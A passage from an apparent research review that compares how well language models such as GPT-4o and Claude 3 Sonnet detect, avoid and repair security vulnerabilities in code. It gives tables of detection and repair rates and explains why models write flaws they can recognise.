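| Model | Flawed programs flagged (of 477) | Clean programs flagged (of 54) | Correct type of flaw |
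|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 475 | 52 | 42.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 469 | 48 | 44.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 451 | 48 | 48.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 391 | 39 | 31.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 189 | 14 | 16.2% |

GPT-4o flagged almost every program, flawed or not. Some of its apparent false alarms may have been correct, because "clean" meant only that the program lacked the one flaw the original researchers had looked for. The prompt also told the models that the code might be vulnerable, which encourages them to answer "yes". Asking the models to choose the type of flaw better tests whether they recognize it. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet did far better than chance at this, but were wrong more than half the time.

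More capable models did not reliably write safer completions. Qwen1.5-7B had the highest share of secure completions (79.0%) but solved only 27.8% of HumanEval problems, while GPT-4o solved 90.2% and wrote secure completions 72.8% of the time. Mou and colleagues did not test whether the completions worked, so some of the weaker models' completions may have been secure only because they did very little.

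### Reviewing and repairing their own code

Mou and colleagues also had each model review the programs it had written and repair the flawed ones. One column of their results is labelled as the share of flawed programs found, but this label seems to be wrong. The values match whole numbers of programs only if they are the share of *safe* programs that the model recognised as safe, so the table interprets them that way.

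| Model | Own flawed programs | Recognised as flawed | Repaired | Own safe programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88 | 68 (77%) | 43 (49%) | 87 of 236 (37%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81 | 66 (81%) | 31 (38%) | 65 of 243 (27%) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 84 | 51 (61%) | 33 (39%) | 55 of 240 (23%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 121 | 74 (61%) | 33 (27%) | 59 of 203 (29%) |

These four models could tell their flawed programs from their safe ones much better than the detection test suggested. The correction also reverses one of the study's findings. Mou and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-7B found 92% of their own flaws, but on this reading the two models found only 21% and 28%.

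If GPT-4o rewrote every program it flagged, it would change more safe programs (87) than flawed ones (68). It could make at most 43 flawed programs secure, so breaking half of the 87 safe ones would cancel the benefit.

Models also repaired their own flawed programs less often than Copilot's. When told the type of weakness, GPT-4o repaired 64% of Copilot's flawed programs but only 49% of its own, and 17 of the 20 models showed the same pattern. This makes sense because a model's own flawed programs are the ones it failed to write securely. These repair rates may be too high, since nobody checked whether the repaired programs worked. Another language model judged the repairs, and it agreed with human experts on only 74% to 78% of programs.

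Outside feedback can help models repair their code. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Copilot Chat fixed up to 55.5% of weaknesses after receiving a scanner's warnings. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) reviews a study by Yan and colleagues in which models that follow instructions well made better repairs when GPT-4o explained the warnings than when they received only the scanner's messages. Models in that study also wrote their own hints about likely flaws before coding, which reduced vulnerabilities even though many of the hints were irrelevant or wrong. Livshits also reviews a study by Chong and colleagues in which GPT-4o often added new vulnerabilities to safe code when asked to fix its own bugs.

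### Why models write flaws they can recognise

Models may be better at recognising flaws than avoiding them because they do not check for flaws unless asked. In that case, a model should be able to fix a flaw once it has found it. Another possible explanation is that finding a flaw is easier than writing working code without it. If so, a model should often recognise a flaw but fail to repair it.

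GPT-4o's results on its own code support both explanations. It recognised 68 of its 88 flawed programs and repaired 43, so there were at least 23 (26%) that it both recognised and repaired, and at least 25 (28%) that it recognised but could not repair. These figures overstate how well it recognised flaws, because it also flagged 37% of its safe programs and some of its correct answers were probably guesses.

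Security reminders also have mixed effects. In some *BaxBench* applications, such as a logging service and a forum, a reminder turned mostly insecure solutions into mostly secure ones, so the models evidently knew how to write those programs safely. But across all applications, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote fewer working programs when told exactly which flaws to avoid, so writing secure code that also works was harder for it than knowing what to avoid.

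Training a model to detect flaws does not necessarily teach it to avoid writing them. Mou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two different mixes of coding examples, with and without 400 examples of vulnerability detection. Adding these examples raised the share of flawed programs the model could repair from 24.5% to 32.9% with one mix and from 11.7% to 31.5% with the other. The share of its own completions that were secure rose by only about one point with either mix. On a separate security test, the model's score improved by 9 points with one mix and did not improve with the other.

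The experiment with insecure codebases showed that current agents also recognise many of the flaws they write. The warning made their code safer, which suggests that they had not been checking enough. But it did not remove the effect, so a lack of attention was probably not the only cause.

Livshits notes that models now find previously unknown vulnerabilities even in heavily tested software, while the code they write often remains insecure. Both can be true because someone searching for vulnerabilities succeeds by finding one, while a programmer has to avoid them all. Suppose a program has three flaws and a model has an independent 50% chance of spotting each. It will find at least one 87.5% of the time, but all three only 12.5% of the time. A model can therefore find many vulnerabilities across thousands of programs and still leave at least one flaw in most of the programs it reviews.
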